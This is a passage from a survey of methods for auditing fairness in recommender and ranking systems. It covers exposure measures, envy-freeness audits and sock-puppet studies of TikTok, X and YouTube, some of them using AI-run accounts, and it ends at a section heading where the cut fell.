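In an older family of tests, the auditor counts how many members of a group appear in the first k places and compares their share with a target. These tests don't use attention curves. Kırnap and colleagues list three common targets: equal shares, the group's share of all items, and its share of the relevant items.

In the university example from Zehlike and colleagues, half of the eight applicants are women, but the top four by score are man, man, woman, man. Replacing the fourth with the next woman makes the top four half female. But men still hold the first two places, so under the logarithmic curve the women get 43 percent less exposure than the men. A stricter test requires proportional shares of men and women in the first place, the first two, the first three and so on, as far as whole numbers allow. Meeting it moves a woman up to second place and cuts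 the gap to 29 percent.

The answer also depends on k. In the list of six software applicants, women hold none of the first three places and half of the first six, and the second figure would be the same however the six were ordered. Counting is still the better method when position within the selection has no effect. If the university interviews all four people regardless of their order, the women ranked third and fourth are at no disadvantage.

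### Scores that can't reach their limits

Many researchers summarise exposure in one number between 0 and 1. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, examined how such numbers behave, mostly for individual items, and found some defect in every measure commonly used for this purpose.

Her smallest example has two users, who each see the same three items in some order. She scores the result with a position-weighted Gini index, where 0 means equal exposure and 1 means the greatest inequality. The fairest pair of lists, which scores 0.037, puts one item second for both users and swaps the other two between first and third. The least fair pair shows both users the same order and scores 0.156. An auditor who found a score of 0.15 might therefore report that the system was close to perfectly fair, even though that score is near the worst possible in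 this example.

Larger systems have the same problem whenever there are fewer places than items. Suppose 100 users each see ten items from a catalogue of 10,000. At most 1,000 different items can appear, so coverage, the share of the catalogue that at least one user sees, can't exceed 0.1. Another measure counts the items that appear at least as often as they would if the places were divided equally, rounded down to a whole number. Here an equal division gives each item a tenth of a place, which rounds down to zero, so every item passes and the system gets a perfect score whatever it recommends.

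The usual entropy formula is undefined if any item is never recommended, because it takes the logarithm of each item's share of recommendations and log 0 doesn't exist. When Rampisela ran seven recommenders on six datasets, at least one item always went unrecommended, so the original formula never gave a result. She fixes this by leaving out items with no recommendations. This matches the standard convention of treating 0 × log 0 as zero, so careful programmers may have avoided the problem already.

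Measures that can be computed often give very different scores for the same recommender. On data from the music site Last.fm, one recommender scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.68 on coverage and 0.76 on the repaired entropy measure, where 1 is fairest on each. Jain's index is the square of the total number of recommendation slots, divided by the number of items times the sum of the squares of each item's slot count, so one very popular item can lower it sharply. Rampisela built an artificial case in which 1,000 users all had the same item at the top and nearly all the other slots held different items, which gave a coverage of 0.9 and a Jain's index close to 0. That system would seem fair to someone who wants new sellers to get a first viewing, but not to someone worried about a dominant seller.

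The measures agree more about which of several systems is fairer. On the Last.fm data, the rank correlation between most of the exposure-only measures was between 0.71 and 1, where 1 means two measures put the recommenders in the same order. On a film dataset, it was at least 0.81. Measures that combine exposure with relevance conflict more. Some rank systems much as an ordinary accuracy score would, and others tend to rank them in the opposite order.

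Rampisela mainly repairs the measures by working out the worst and best scores possible with the given numbers of users, items and places, then stretching the scale so that those scores become 0 and 1. This doesn't always work, because the position-weighted Gini index has no known formula for the best score when places outnumber items. In the two-user example, her correction moves the worst score to 1, but the best comes out at 0.24 instead of 0. She advises using the original measures only to compare systems, and the corrected ones to judge how fair a single system is. She also recommends reporting fairness and relevance separately. For those who need one figure, she proposes computing the best combinations of the two that the data allow and measuring how far a system falls short of them.

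### Merit from clicks, and missing labels

A perfectly scaled measure can still give the wrong result if the merit scores are wrong. Platforms often estimate merit from clicks, and clicks depend on past exposure. Suppose the software-jobs site has always listed the men first. Under the logarithmic curve, every employer looks at the first man, and 80 percent click on him. Only 43 percent look at the first woman, and 77 percent of those click, so her click rate is 33 percent. The average click rate is 0.563 for the men and 0.298 for the women, a ratio of 1.89, but the men get only 1.82 times the women's exposure. An auditor who took clicks as merit would conclude that the women were getting slightly more exposure than they deserved.

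The usual correction divides each click rate by the position bias, which restores the first woman's relevance to 0.77. Singh and Joachims point to learning methods that correct for biased clicks in this way. The correction needs the right attention curve, however. If attention really halved with each place and the auditor assumed the logarithmic curve, her relevance would come out at 0.22. As Heuss and colleagues warn, conspicuous items cause a similar error, because the clicks that they attract by standing out look like evidence of relevance. The correction also can't help an item that nobody has seen, and it leaves any prejudice among the employers in place. (When a system learns from its own clicks, these errors can also build up over time.)

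Auditors need to know which group each item belongs to before they can apply group criteria, and platforms rarely hold that information. The law may restrict its collection, and paying people to label every item is expensive. Kırnap and colleagues propose labelling a random sample in which items near the top are more likely to be chosen, since they account for most of the exposure. Each labelled item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item that had a one in ten chance counts as ten. The estimate is correct on average for any sampling plan that gives every relevant item some chance, although a bad plan makes it noisier. It also assumes that the labels are right, so if labellers guess gender from first names, their mistakes will affect the result however good the sampling is.

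### Should merit count at all?

The main argument for allocating exposure by merit is that ignoring merit can make rankings less useful to the people searching. When the women in the example were unsuitable for the job, equal exposure reduced employers' utility by a fifth, and few job sites could keep their customers after a loss that large. Singh and Joachims think the fair way to share exposure depends on the setting. Someone looking for a particular book in a library has a strong claim to see it first, and the other books have hardly any claim to be seen, but job applicants do have one.

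The argument against allocating exposure by merit is that the merit score may contain the bias under investigation. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predicted relevance as the best available evidence of what each item deserves. That is reasonable for a designer who trusts the predictions, but an auditor who does the same will be checking the platform against its own predictions. If the platform underrates women, it can give them less exposure and still pass. Biega and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that equal attention may be the right standard if there is reason to suspect bias and no reliable way to correct it. They would also use it where a list answers no query, such as the candidates on an election information page. Kırnap and colleagues go further with their exposure measure. They report the protected group's exposure without a merit target and treat relevance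 as a separate question.

Even people who agree that attention should depend on merit may disagree about whether it should be proportional to merit. Proportionality assumes that an item with twice the relevance deserves twice the attention. That makes sense if relevance is a probability, but less if it is a star rating. Five stars is 1.25 times four stars if the scale starts at zero, but 1.33 times if the lowest rating, one star, counts as zero. The problem was largely absent from the Airbnb tests because guests rated most flats highly, so proportional and equal attention were nearly the same. On a site with more varied ratings, an auditor could change the verdict just by moving the zero point.

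## Would users prefer someone else's recommendations?

Exposure measures assess how a ranking treats the items in it. To assess how it treats users, auditors have mostly relied on two tests, which Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) call recommendation parity and equal user utility. In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, they argue that both tests can mislead when a system personalises its results.

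Recommendation parity requires different users, or groups of users, to get the same mix of items. A job site that shows women fewer engineering jobs than men fails this test. The cause might be discrimination, or the women on that site might have been looking for other work, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Equal user utility requires everyone to be equally satisfied, for example by liking the same share of what they see. But a listener who likes half of her songs may be harder to please than one who likes 80 percent. In that case, the easiest way to equalise their satisfaction is to give the more satisfied listener worse songs. When Do and colleagues pushed simulated recommenders towards equal utility, total utility fell by 10 percent on music data and 5 percent on film data.

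*Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) reviews other measures and finds similar gaps. Some treat any difference in accuracy between users as unfair, even if one user has rare tastes or a short history. Another checks that similar users get similar lists but ignores whether the users like those lists. The paper's own measure averages the differences in accuracy between pairs of users, giving more weight to pairs with similar histories. This is an improvement, but it still compares one person's satisfaction with another's.

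### Envy-freeness

Do and colleagues avoid that comparison by using an idea that the economist Duncan Foley applied to the division of resources in the 1960s. A recommender is envy-free if no user would prefer another user's recommendations to her own.

Let πᵐ be user m's policy, the rule that picks her recommendations in each context, such as after a particular song. Let uᵐ(π) be the average reward she would get from policy π, for example the share of its recommendations she would like. The system is ε-envy-free if, for every pair of users m and n,

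uᵐ(πⁿ) ≤ uᵐ(πᵐ) + ε

If she likes 40 percent of her own recommendations and ε is 0.05, she must like no more than 45 percent of anyone else's. The context stays hers, so the comparison is with what n's policy would play after the song she has just heard.

Checking every user against every other is impractical on a large site, so there is a relaxed version. It counts user m as envious only if more than a share γ of the other policies would beat her own by more than ε:

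P[uᵐ(πⁿ) > uᵐ(πᵐ) + ε] > γ, with n drawn at random

The system passes if at most a share λ of its users are envious. If both shares are set at 10 percent, then for at least 90 percent of users, no more than 10 percent of the other users' policies can be clearly better than their own.

### Why past data can't settle it

A platform has data on how a user reacted to what it showed her, but little on how she would have reacted to what it showed someone else. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore describes envy based on true preferences as difficult to measure from stored data.

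An auditor who relied on the platform's own predictions of what people like would find no envy on any site that sorts by those predictions, however bad they were. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) took preferences as known, and in its experiments, giving each customer the items with the highest scores produced zero envy because no other list could score higher for that customer.

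Rampisela and colleagues instead hid part of each user's history and checked whether other people's lists contained more of the hidden items than the user's own list. On a short-video dataset, between 39 and 91 percent of users counted as envious, depending on the recommender. But each list had ten places, so one more hidden item raised its accuracy by 0.1, twice the threshold for envy. With about 3,500 other lists to choose from, many users would find one with an extra hidden item by luck.

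### How the audit works

Do and colleagues propose asking users directly, by showing them other people's recommendations. Their algorithm, OCEF (Online Certification of Envy-Freeness), treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone has to learn which of several options pays best by trying them. For one user, the options are her own policy and K others. The audit repeats these steps:

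1. Pick one of the other policies still in the running, for instance at random.
2. Show the user a recommendation from it. Show her one of her own instead if the estimate for her own policy is less precise than the estimate for a rival, or if the experiment might exceed its limit on losses.
3. Record whether she liked it, and update the upper and lower confidence bounds on that policy's average reward.
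4. Drop every rival whose upper bound is no more than ε above the lower bound of her own policy.
5. Stop and report envy if a rival's lower bound is above her own policy's upper bound. Stop and report no envy if no rivals are left.

Suppose the bounds on her own policy are 0.40 and 0.44, and ε is 0.05. The auditor can drop a rival with bounds of 0.30 and 0.43, since it can be at most 0.03 better, which is less than ε. If a rival's bounds are 0.45 and 0.52, that proves envy, because its lower bound is above her policy's upper bound. The bounds are wide enough that, with probability 1 − δ, they all hold at every step, so the auditor can check them after each recommendation without raising the error rate.

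The limit on losses requires that, at every point in the audit, her expected average reward stay above 1 − α times what her own policy would have given her. If α is 0.05, someone who would normally like 40 of her first 100 recommendations should still like at least 38 on average.

A second algorithm audits the whole system by running OCEF on a random sample of users, each with a random sample of rival policies. With λ and γ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, it needs 41 users and 75 rival policies per user, regardless of how many users the site has.

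A pass is much more informative than a fail, because the audit stops and fails the site as soon as it finds one user who would do better, by any margin, under one other policy. If every user of a site would clearly prefer 5 percent of the other policies, the site is within the 10 percent allowance. But a sample of 75 other policies would include at least one of the better ones 98 percent of the time, so the site would almost certainly fail.

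### What the simulations found

In their tests, Do and colleagues simulated the users. They took the listening histories of about 1,900 people on Last.fm and the ratings of 2,000 people on the film site MovieLens, kept 2,500 items from each site, and used a model to fill in the missing preferences. They treated the completed data as the users' true preferences and trained a simulated recommender on 70 percent of it. The simulated users then liked or disliked what it showed them.

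On both datasets they audited two recommenders, one that chose fairly randomly and was envy-free, and one that concentrated on its top predictions and left some users envious. Auditing the envy-free recommender made users' recommendations somewhat worse, and the loss grew as the limit on losses was relaxed. Auditing the other recommender showed the envious users better recommendations than they normally got.

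A stricter limit can shorten the audit. In three of four small test problems with nine rivals, the audit was shortest at an intermediate setting. Showing users more of their own recommendations makes the one estimate that every comparison depends on more precise, but a very strict limit leaves few chances to test a rival.

### Could a real user finish it?

The formula for the confidence bounds gives a rough estimate of the time needed. With 75 rivals and the settings above, ruling out each policy that suits the user exactly as well as her own takes about 20,000 recommendations, even if the auditor already knows how much she likes her own. Ruling out a much worse policy, with a success rate of 30 percent when hers is 60 percent, takes about 400. If she plays 50 songs a day, ruling out 75 policies that bad would take 19 months, and ruling out 75 equally good ones would take more than 80 years.

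This is a serious problem, because the method assumes that tastes and policies stay fixed throughout the audit. Do and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable if important changes take weeks. In AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022), Do named changes in user behaviour during the audit as the next thing to model. The audit itself may cause some of these changes, since the songs it plays become part of the user's history.

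If a thousand people had nearly the same tastes and policies, they could split the 1.5 million trials among them and finish in about a month. Do and colleagues define a group version of envy-freeness for such cases, but it doesn't work when a group's members get very different recommendations, because the group's average policy then doesn't resemble any member's own.

The auditor also needs the platform's help to run one user's policy on another, and outsiders can rarely get that help. Recommendations can reveal private information. If B has been reading about a disease, A may start seeing articles about it, and in a small group A might guess that the recommendations are B's. Do and colleagues leave the auditor to resolve the privacy and ethical questions beforehand.

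### Fairness to sellers can create envy

Platforms may also have to share exposure fairly between categories of items. Under equal exposure, a category's share depends only on how many items it has. Do and colleagues prove that giving each user the best recommendations this rule allows never creates envy. The rule is the same for every user, so any policy the system may use for user B is also allowed for user A. If B's policy suited A better, the system would already have chosen it for A.

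This argument fails when exposure depends on merit, because each user's own tastes then determine what the system may show her. Do and colleagues give an example with two users and four items, here two songs from each of two record labels:

| | Label X, song 1 | Label X, song 2 | Label Y, song 3 | Label Y, song 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of liking it | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ben's chance of liking it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
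| How often Ana hears it | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| How often Ben hears it | 60% | 0 | 40% | 0 |

Ana's scores add up to 1.0 for label X and 1.5 for label Y, so Y gets 60 percent of her plays. The system gives all of those plays to song 3, the better of Y's two songs for her. She likes 88 percent of what she hears, but would like 92 percent of Ben's recommendations, and Ben would like 92 percent of hers. Ana would prefer Ben's recommendations because song 4's score raises label Y's share of her plays, even though the system never plays her that song. If each label got half the plays, both users would like 90 percent and neither would envy the other. An auditor who finds envy should therefore check whether a rule protecting sellers produced it.

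### When everyone gets the same bad list

When Do and colleagues made their simulated recommender so simple that it showed everyone the same popular items, envy was zero because nobody could prefer someone else's list. Envy appeared when the model was complex enough to personalise but too crude to do it well, and declined as the model improved.

Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envy-Free but Still Unfair* that this is a reason to reject the test for personalised systems. They imagine 99 users who like only blue items and one who likes only red. If everyone gets five blue items, the red user likes nothing on her list, but no one else has a list she would like better. The objection is strong because a crude recommender is most likely to fail people with unusual tastes. An auditor could partly answer it by adding specially designed policies to the comparison, such as an all-red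 list, but someone would have to think of those policies first.

Aird and colleagues' converse example is less convincing. Each user gets two items of the colour she likes and three of the other. They call this perfectly fair because everyone is equally satisfied, although the blue users would all prefer the red user's list and she would prefer any of theirs. But if the two groups swapped lists, everybody would get three items they like instead of two, so the envy test detects a real fault that a test of equal satisfaction misses.

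### When only one person can have the item

Do and colleagues assume that any number of users can receive the same item. That is true of films and songs, but a job, a flat or a doctor's appointment usually goes to one person. Showing the vacancies recommended to B to A alone measures only the direct effect on A, and much of the benefit could disappear if the site showed them to everyone who wanted them.

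*FEIR* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a measure called inferiority, the disadvantage a user faces against better-suited people who get the same recommendation. In its example, two people are both recommended the vacancy that one of them likes best. Neither envies the other, but the one who likes it best has a suitability of 0.4, while her rival's is 0.8. Recommending separate vacancies can remove the competition but create envy. On data from the job site CareerBuilder, with ten recommendations per person, the paper's method could cut inferiority by 92 percent while keeping at least 95 percent of the original utility. But this test used a single score for both preference and suitability, so it couldn't represent people who want jobs they are unlikely to get.

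*ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) addresses the same crowding by spreading vacancies more evenly across job seekers. An envy audit alone would miss this crowding, because a site could recommend one vacancy to a thousand people without giving any of them a reason to envy the others' lists.

On dating sites, users are also the items being recommended. Tomita and Yokoyama (2024), in *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets*, say that one user envies another if they would expect more matches with the other's places in people's recommendation lists. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026), they report that maximising total matches causes considerable envy. Maximising the product of users' expected matches nearly removes the envy, because the product falls sharply if anyone has almost no expected matches, and it keeps the number of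 matches competitive. Their model takes estimated preferences as given and lets one person match with any number of others, so it ignores the limit on how many dates a popular user can go on.

For jobs, the auditor also has to decide what counts as a reward. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that a vacancy's value depends on both how much the person would like the job and their chance of getting it, and that clicks and applications measure this value imperfectly. In a field experiment with the French public employment service, however, ranking vacancies by predicted applications did almost as well as a rule designed to combine liking and the chance of getting the job. Applications may therefore be an acceptable reward for an envy audit. But the model leaves out competition between job seekers, so a person's estimated chance of getting a job stays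 the same whether the service recommends it to one person or to a thousand.

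## What can fake accounts reveal?

An envy audit needs help from the platform, which outsiders can rarely get. They can, however, run sock puppets, which are accounts that imitate users. An auditor can make two puppets differ in just one way, unlike real people, who differ in many ways at once.

### One audit, step by step

In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) asked whether TikTok orders the comments under a video differently for left-leaning and right-leaning Americans. TikTok offers only one way to sort comments, so users can't switch to chronological order.

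The audit used 25 fake accounts. Ten were trained as left-leaning users and ten as right-leaning users, while the other five had no history and served as a control.

Training gives a fake account a viewing history. In a pilot, playing partisan videos did too little to make the recommendations political, which shows how an audit's settings can decide its result. Yan and Wu therefore had each account search for five channels on its side of politics, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. They matched the left and right channels by type and roughly by number of followers. They avoided likes and follows because these would have inflated real creators' counts, although earlier research had found that both strongly influenced TikTok's recommendations.

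The next step is to check that the platform has picked up the intended profile. Without this check, a finding of no difference could mean that the training failed. Yan and Wu fetched about 60 recommended videos per account and labelled each one by hand. They did not play the videos, because that would have added to the viewing history. An account passed if more than 35 percent of its videos were political and more of them leaned toward its intended side than toward the other. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, the nine left-leaning accounts got 45 percent left-leaning videos and 5 percent right-leaning ones. The eight right-leaning accounts got 41 percent right-leaning videos and 6 percent left-leaning ones. Dropping the three accounts that failed means the audit covers only accounts whose feeds were already partisan, not everyone with that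 viewing history.

The 22 remaining accounts opened the same 65 election videos from politically neutral channels, and a script recorded the first 50 comments in order.

Finally, the auditor compares the groups. Two accounts on the same side also see somewhat different orders, so Yan and Wu ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their comment lists differed and calculated

R = (average rank of pairs from different sides − average rank of pairs from the same side) / (N(N − 1)/4)

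where N is the number of accounts. R is 1 if every pair from different sides differs more than every pair from the same side, and about 0 if the side makes no difference. All the accounts saw nearly the same set of comments, but more than a quarter of the videos had an R above 0.25 for their order. In a group of 14 videos, randomly reassigning the lists produced differences as large as the real ones less than 1 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such video in 65, so the reordering is probably real.

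Whether the reordering favours a user's own side is much less clear. Only five of the 14 videos had enough comments from both sides to tell, and all five came from C-SPAN. Right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments at some of the top ten positions, but the results for left-leaning comments had no consistent direction. Yan and Wu ran 100 tests, covering ten positions and two kinds of comment on each of the five videos, and about five would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

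### Twins, waiting times and clones

The pairs from the same side serve the same purpose as the twin accounts that Hannak and colleagues used in a 2013 study of search engines, later extended as *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). Twins have the same settings and history and run the same search at the same moment. If their results differ, the cause must be something other than personalisation, such as two servers with slightly different indexes. Suppose 5 percent of results differ between twins, while 8 percent differ between accounts with different stated ages. Only the extra 3 points can be attributed to age, but an auditor without twins would attribute all 8 to it.

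One search can also affect the results of the next, which researchers call carry-over. On Google in autumn 2012, searching for "test" could change the results of a later search for "touring", even for people without an account. The effect disappeared after ten minutes. Hoang (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, therefore had all accounts search at the same time and then wait 11 minutes.

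Waiting doesn't help with a feed that draws on everything an account has done. One solution is to use each puppet only once. Another is to copy it, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They recorded the messages that TikTok's app sends when an account watches or skips a video, and sent the same messages from new accounts, so that TikTok registered views that had never taken place. An auditor can use this method to give several accounts the same history and then make each one behave differently. As a check, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. TikTok offered the clones about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than it offered three fresh accounts. Each account's figure came from 200 videos, so the check could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

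### Does "Not Interested" work?

Kaplan and colleagues used clones to test whether users can get rid of a topic on TikTok. They did 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed. The topic made up 38 to 45 percent of those 200 videos, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for accounts that skipped everything.

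The clones then signaled disinterest in the topic, some by skipping the videos and others by marking them "Not Interested", an option in TikTok's share menu. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16 percent for those that skipped, and 4.75 percent for those that used the option. "Not Interested" was clearly more effective than skipping in ten of the 15 runs.

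After another 200 videos, some of the clones started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account got significantly more videos on the topic than a clone that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". "Relapse" overstates the result, since any recommender that responds to viewing will offer more cooking videos to someone who has started watching them again. The difference between the two counts is more informative, because it suggests that "Not Interested" has a more lasting effect than skipping.

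### Changing the label and keeping the behaviour

An auditor can give cloned accounts the same history and then make them behave differently. To test whether a platform treats people differently because of who they appear to be, an auditor has to keep the behaviour the same and vary the profile. Comparing real users aged 25 and 55 doesn't isolate the effect of age, because they also like different posts.

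Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define an estimand for this purpose. Let S be the attributes that the platform can see or infer, such as age. Let π be the account's behaviour policy, the rule that turns each post it sees into an action. Let Y summarise what the account saw, for instance the share of toxic posts. The effect of changing the attribute from s₀ to s₁ is

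Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

where E is the average over all the ways the run could go.

Morosini and colleagues create many copies of an account that follow the same rule for reacting to the feed, assign a label such as age at random, and compare the groups' averages. They hold the rule fixed because they can't hold the account's history fixed, as a perturbation test would. A different age may change the first day's feed, which changes what the account likes, which changes the second day's feed. The counterfactual is therefore a group of copies rather than a second run of the same account. The estimate covers all the label's effects during the run, including those that come through this feedback loop.

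The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to decide how the fake accounts behaved. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home city and one of the Pew Research Center's nine political types. They planned 80 accounts for each persona. Twenty had a profile that matched the persona, 20 had a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a different gender. X could read age from the birth date and infer gender from the display name and location from the internet connection. The model's instructions did not change with the profile, so a model playing a 40-year-old woman still reacted as one when the profile gave her age as 22.

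The accounts ran on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each was scheduled for four sessions a day on the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and four on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The paper's headline figure is 1,120 accounts, but many failed X's sign-up checks and 826 ran, for a median of 12 days. They recorded more than 200,000 exposures (posts that appeared on an account's screen).

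### What X amplified

Amplification here is the percentage by which a type of post was more common in "For You" than in "Following".

| Type of post | Share of "Following" | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (unclear) | −1% (unclear) | −17% |
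| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% (unclear) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |

("Unclear" means that the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.)

The percentage increases look larger than the changes a user would notice. Toxic posts rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 percent of the feed, and political posts from 38 to about 43 percent. Right-leaning posts gained about equally for left- and right-leaning users, which doesn't fit the idea that the feed simply gives people more of what they agree with.

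These results don't establish that X's ranking favours the right. "For You" includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the figures combine a change of sources with a change of order. Right-leaning posts may also have attracted the most attention in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. "Following" isn't a neutral baseline either, because the language model chose whom to follow at sign-up from X's own suggestions. A left-leaning account that follows polite people sees few toxic posts in "Following", so a few more in "For You" can produce a large percentage increase.

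The comparison between the two sides also rests on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas. Three of the right-leaning personas belong to Pew's "Ambivalent Right", a group in which more people feel coldly than warmly towards Trump.

### Did age, gender or location matter?

To measure the effect of the labels, Morosini and colleagues took each account's share of a type of post in "For You", subtracted its share in "Following", and compared the differences across profiles. Averaged over all personas, the labels made little difference. The study tested three labels on six kinds of content, and two of the 18 effects were significant at the 5 percent level. An older age was associated with 0.8 points more toxic content, and a more urban location with 1.6 points less polarising content. Neither effect remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the averages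 aren't precise enough to rule out modest effects. For example, the interval for the effect of a male profile on political posts runs from −1.5 to +3.3 points.

For single personas, however, 26 of 252 effects passed the threshold, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests for all six kinds of content also rejected the hypothesis that the labels had no effect on any persona. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the same label can push the feed in different directions for different kinds of user, so an audit that averages over everyone may miss discrimination against some of them.

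That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for amplification, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory. Each combination of persona and label had about 15 accounts, and joint tests can reject the null hypothesis too often when groups are that small. Opposite signs can also be misleading, because the gender change went from man to woman in eight personas and from woman to man in six. The signs would therefore differ even if X treated gender the same way for everyone. The overall average accounts for direction and shows no clear effect of gender.

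### Do the model's own biases cancel out?

A language model may react to posts in ways that no real person with that profile would. In this audit, GPT-4o opened the replies to 57 percent of the posts and followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. Morosini and colleagues argue that such biases cancel out because every copy of a persona shares them and the analysis subtracts one group's results from another's.

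The model's habits cancel out if they add the same amount to every copy's result. If they raise the toxic share by 2 points regardless of the profile, subtracting one result from another removes those 2 points. But the habits affect the feed through X's algorithm, which may respond to them differently depending on the label.

Suppose 3 percent of the posts in a feed are toxic when an account never opens replies. This share rises in proportion to how many posts' replies the account opens, reaching 5 percent for a young profile and 7 percent for an old one if the account opens them all. A person who opens the replies to a tenth of posts would see 3.2 percent toxic posts with the young profile and 3.4 percent with the old one, a difference of 0.2 points. Fake accounts that open the replies to 57 percent of posts would see 4.14 and 5.28 percent, a difference of 1.14 points. Both fake accounts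 open replies more often than the person does, by the same amount, and this makes the effect of age look nearly six times as large as it is for the person.

The audit's own findings make this kind of interaction more plausible. If a label's effect varies by persona, it probably varies with behaviour, because most of the data X has on a persona is about its behaviour. Stronger evidence that effects differ between personas therefore weakens the claim that the biases cancel.

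The design can still show that X uses a label, because the accounts only need to behave consistently. But we would need evidence that the model reacts as people do before assuming that an effect would be the same size for them. Morosini and colleagues accept that they don't know how well GPT-4o imitates people on social media. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) proposes eleven tests that compare simulated populations with human data, including some on what people do rather than what they say in surveys.

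Auditors can also give the model a smaller role. In *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report from the Slovak research institute KInIT, the model only labels each video's topic and stance, and a fixed rule picks the action. The account watches, likes and bookmarks videos that match its assigned interest and skips the rest. This behaviour isn't realistic either, but readers can see exactly what it was. The labelling has to be fast, because an account signals interest if it stays on a short video for a few seconds while waiting for the label.

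One of KInIT's audits applied this method to the EU's ban on profiling-based advertising to minors. It gave minor and adult TikTok accounts the same interests, calculated what share of the ads each account saw matched its interest, and subtracted the share on that topic among ads seen by accounts of the same age with other interests. The formally labelled ads shown to minors appeared to comply with the ban, but influencers' promotional posts closely followed the minors' interests, most closely when nobody had disclosed the promotion. The audit had only eight simulated users, and the researchers dropped the two interested in politics because the labels for that topic were unreliable.

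### Kyrgyz cartoons on YouTube

Parents in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, told ethnographers that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Empire Amplifier* by running fake accounts on computers inside the country, using each account only once. Students labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand because the available software couldn't transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

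The homepage showed a new visitor in Bishkek about equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz videos. The mix was nearly the same in Kochkor, a village in a region where 0.06 percent of people are native Russian speakers.

A puppet imitated a child who prefers Kyrgyz by watching ten Kyrgyz children's videos. It then browsed for eight steps, each time choosing a recommendation or returning to the homepage. Kyrgyz was the most common language at first, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words were both more common. Puppets that began with Kyrgyz videos for adults continued to get mostly Kyrgyz ones. When a puppet watched the adults' videos before the children's, as might happen on a shared family phone, Kyrgyz remained more common than Russian and English throughout. Parents could try watching in this order without YouTube's cooperation.

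The puppets browsed at random, so a child who kept picking Kyrgyz videos might have been recommended more of them. But the adult puppets also browsed at random and fared better, so random browsing can't explain the difference between the two groups. Two channels alone had more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz videos for children, so YouTube hadn't run out of material. But the relative size or popularity of the catalogues in each language may still play a part, and Escher and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

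### Real users and the people ranked

None of these audits can measure how common an experience is, because a puppet shows what happens to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users will get the same results from "Not Interested", since people have several interests at once and may be less persistent than a script. They also point out that a statistically clear reduction can still disappoint someone who wanted the topic gone, so the complaints about the feature may be justified.

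Observing people can supply part of what fake accounts miss. In the earlier fieldwork with 15 Bishkek families, researchers recorded children watching 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. They recruited the families through personal networks, so the figure doesn't describe the whole country, but it shows that the parents' worry has a basis outside the experiment.

Puppets provide even less information about the people being ranked. An item's exposure depends on all its viewers, but a puppet records only what one account is shown. The Kyrgyz audit, for example, counted the languages of recommended videos, and a Kyrgyz cartoon channel could have lost half its viewers that month without changing those counts. To estimate exposure from puppet data, an auditor would need to know how many real users resemble each puppet, and X's users aren't divided equally among 14 personas. A puppet audit also changes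 only a handful of accounts on a platform with millions, so it can't show how creators would respond if the platform changed its ranking for everyone.

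## Why do audits of the same platform disagree?

Audits of X disagree with each other, as do audits of YouTube, and much of the conflict comes from what the auditors compared and how they counted. In the audit of X with AI-run accounts, right-leaning posts were more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Researchers at Twitter, as X was then called, had already found a tilt to the right in data from 2020. But a later study rebuilt their test on a simulated platform and concluded that the ranking mostly showed people politicians they already agreed with. The YouTube audits disagree more sharply. One found that recommendations offered partisans more and more videos from problematic channels, and another found that recommendations were milder than what partisans chose for themselves.

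### Twitter's own experiment

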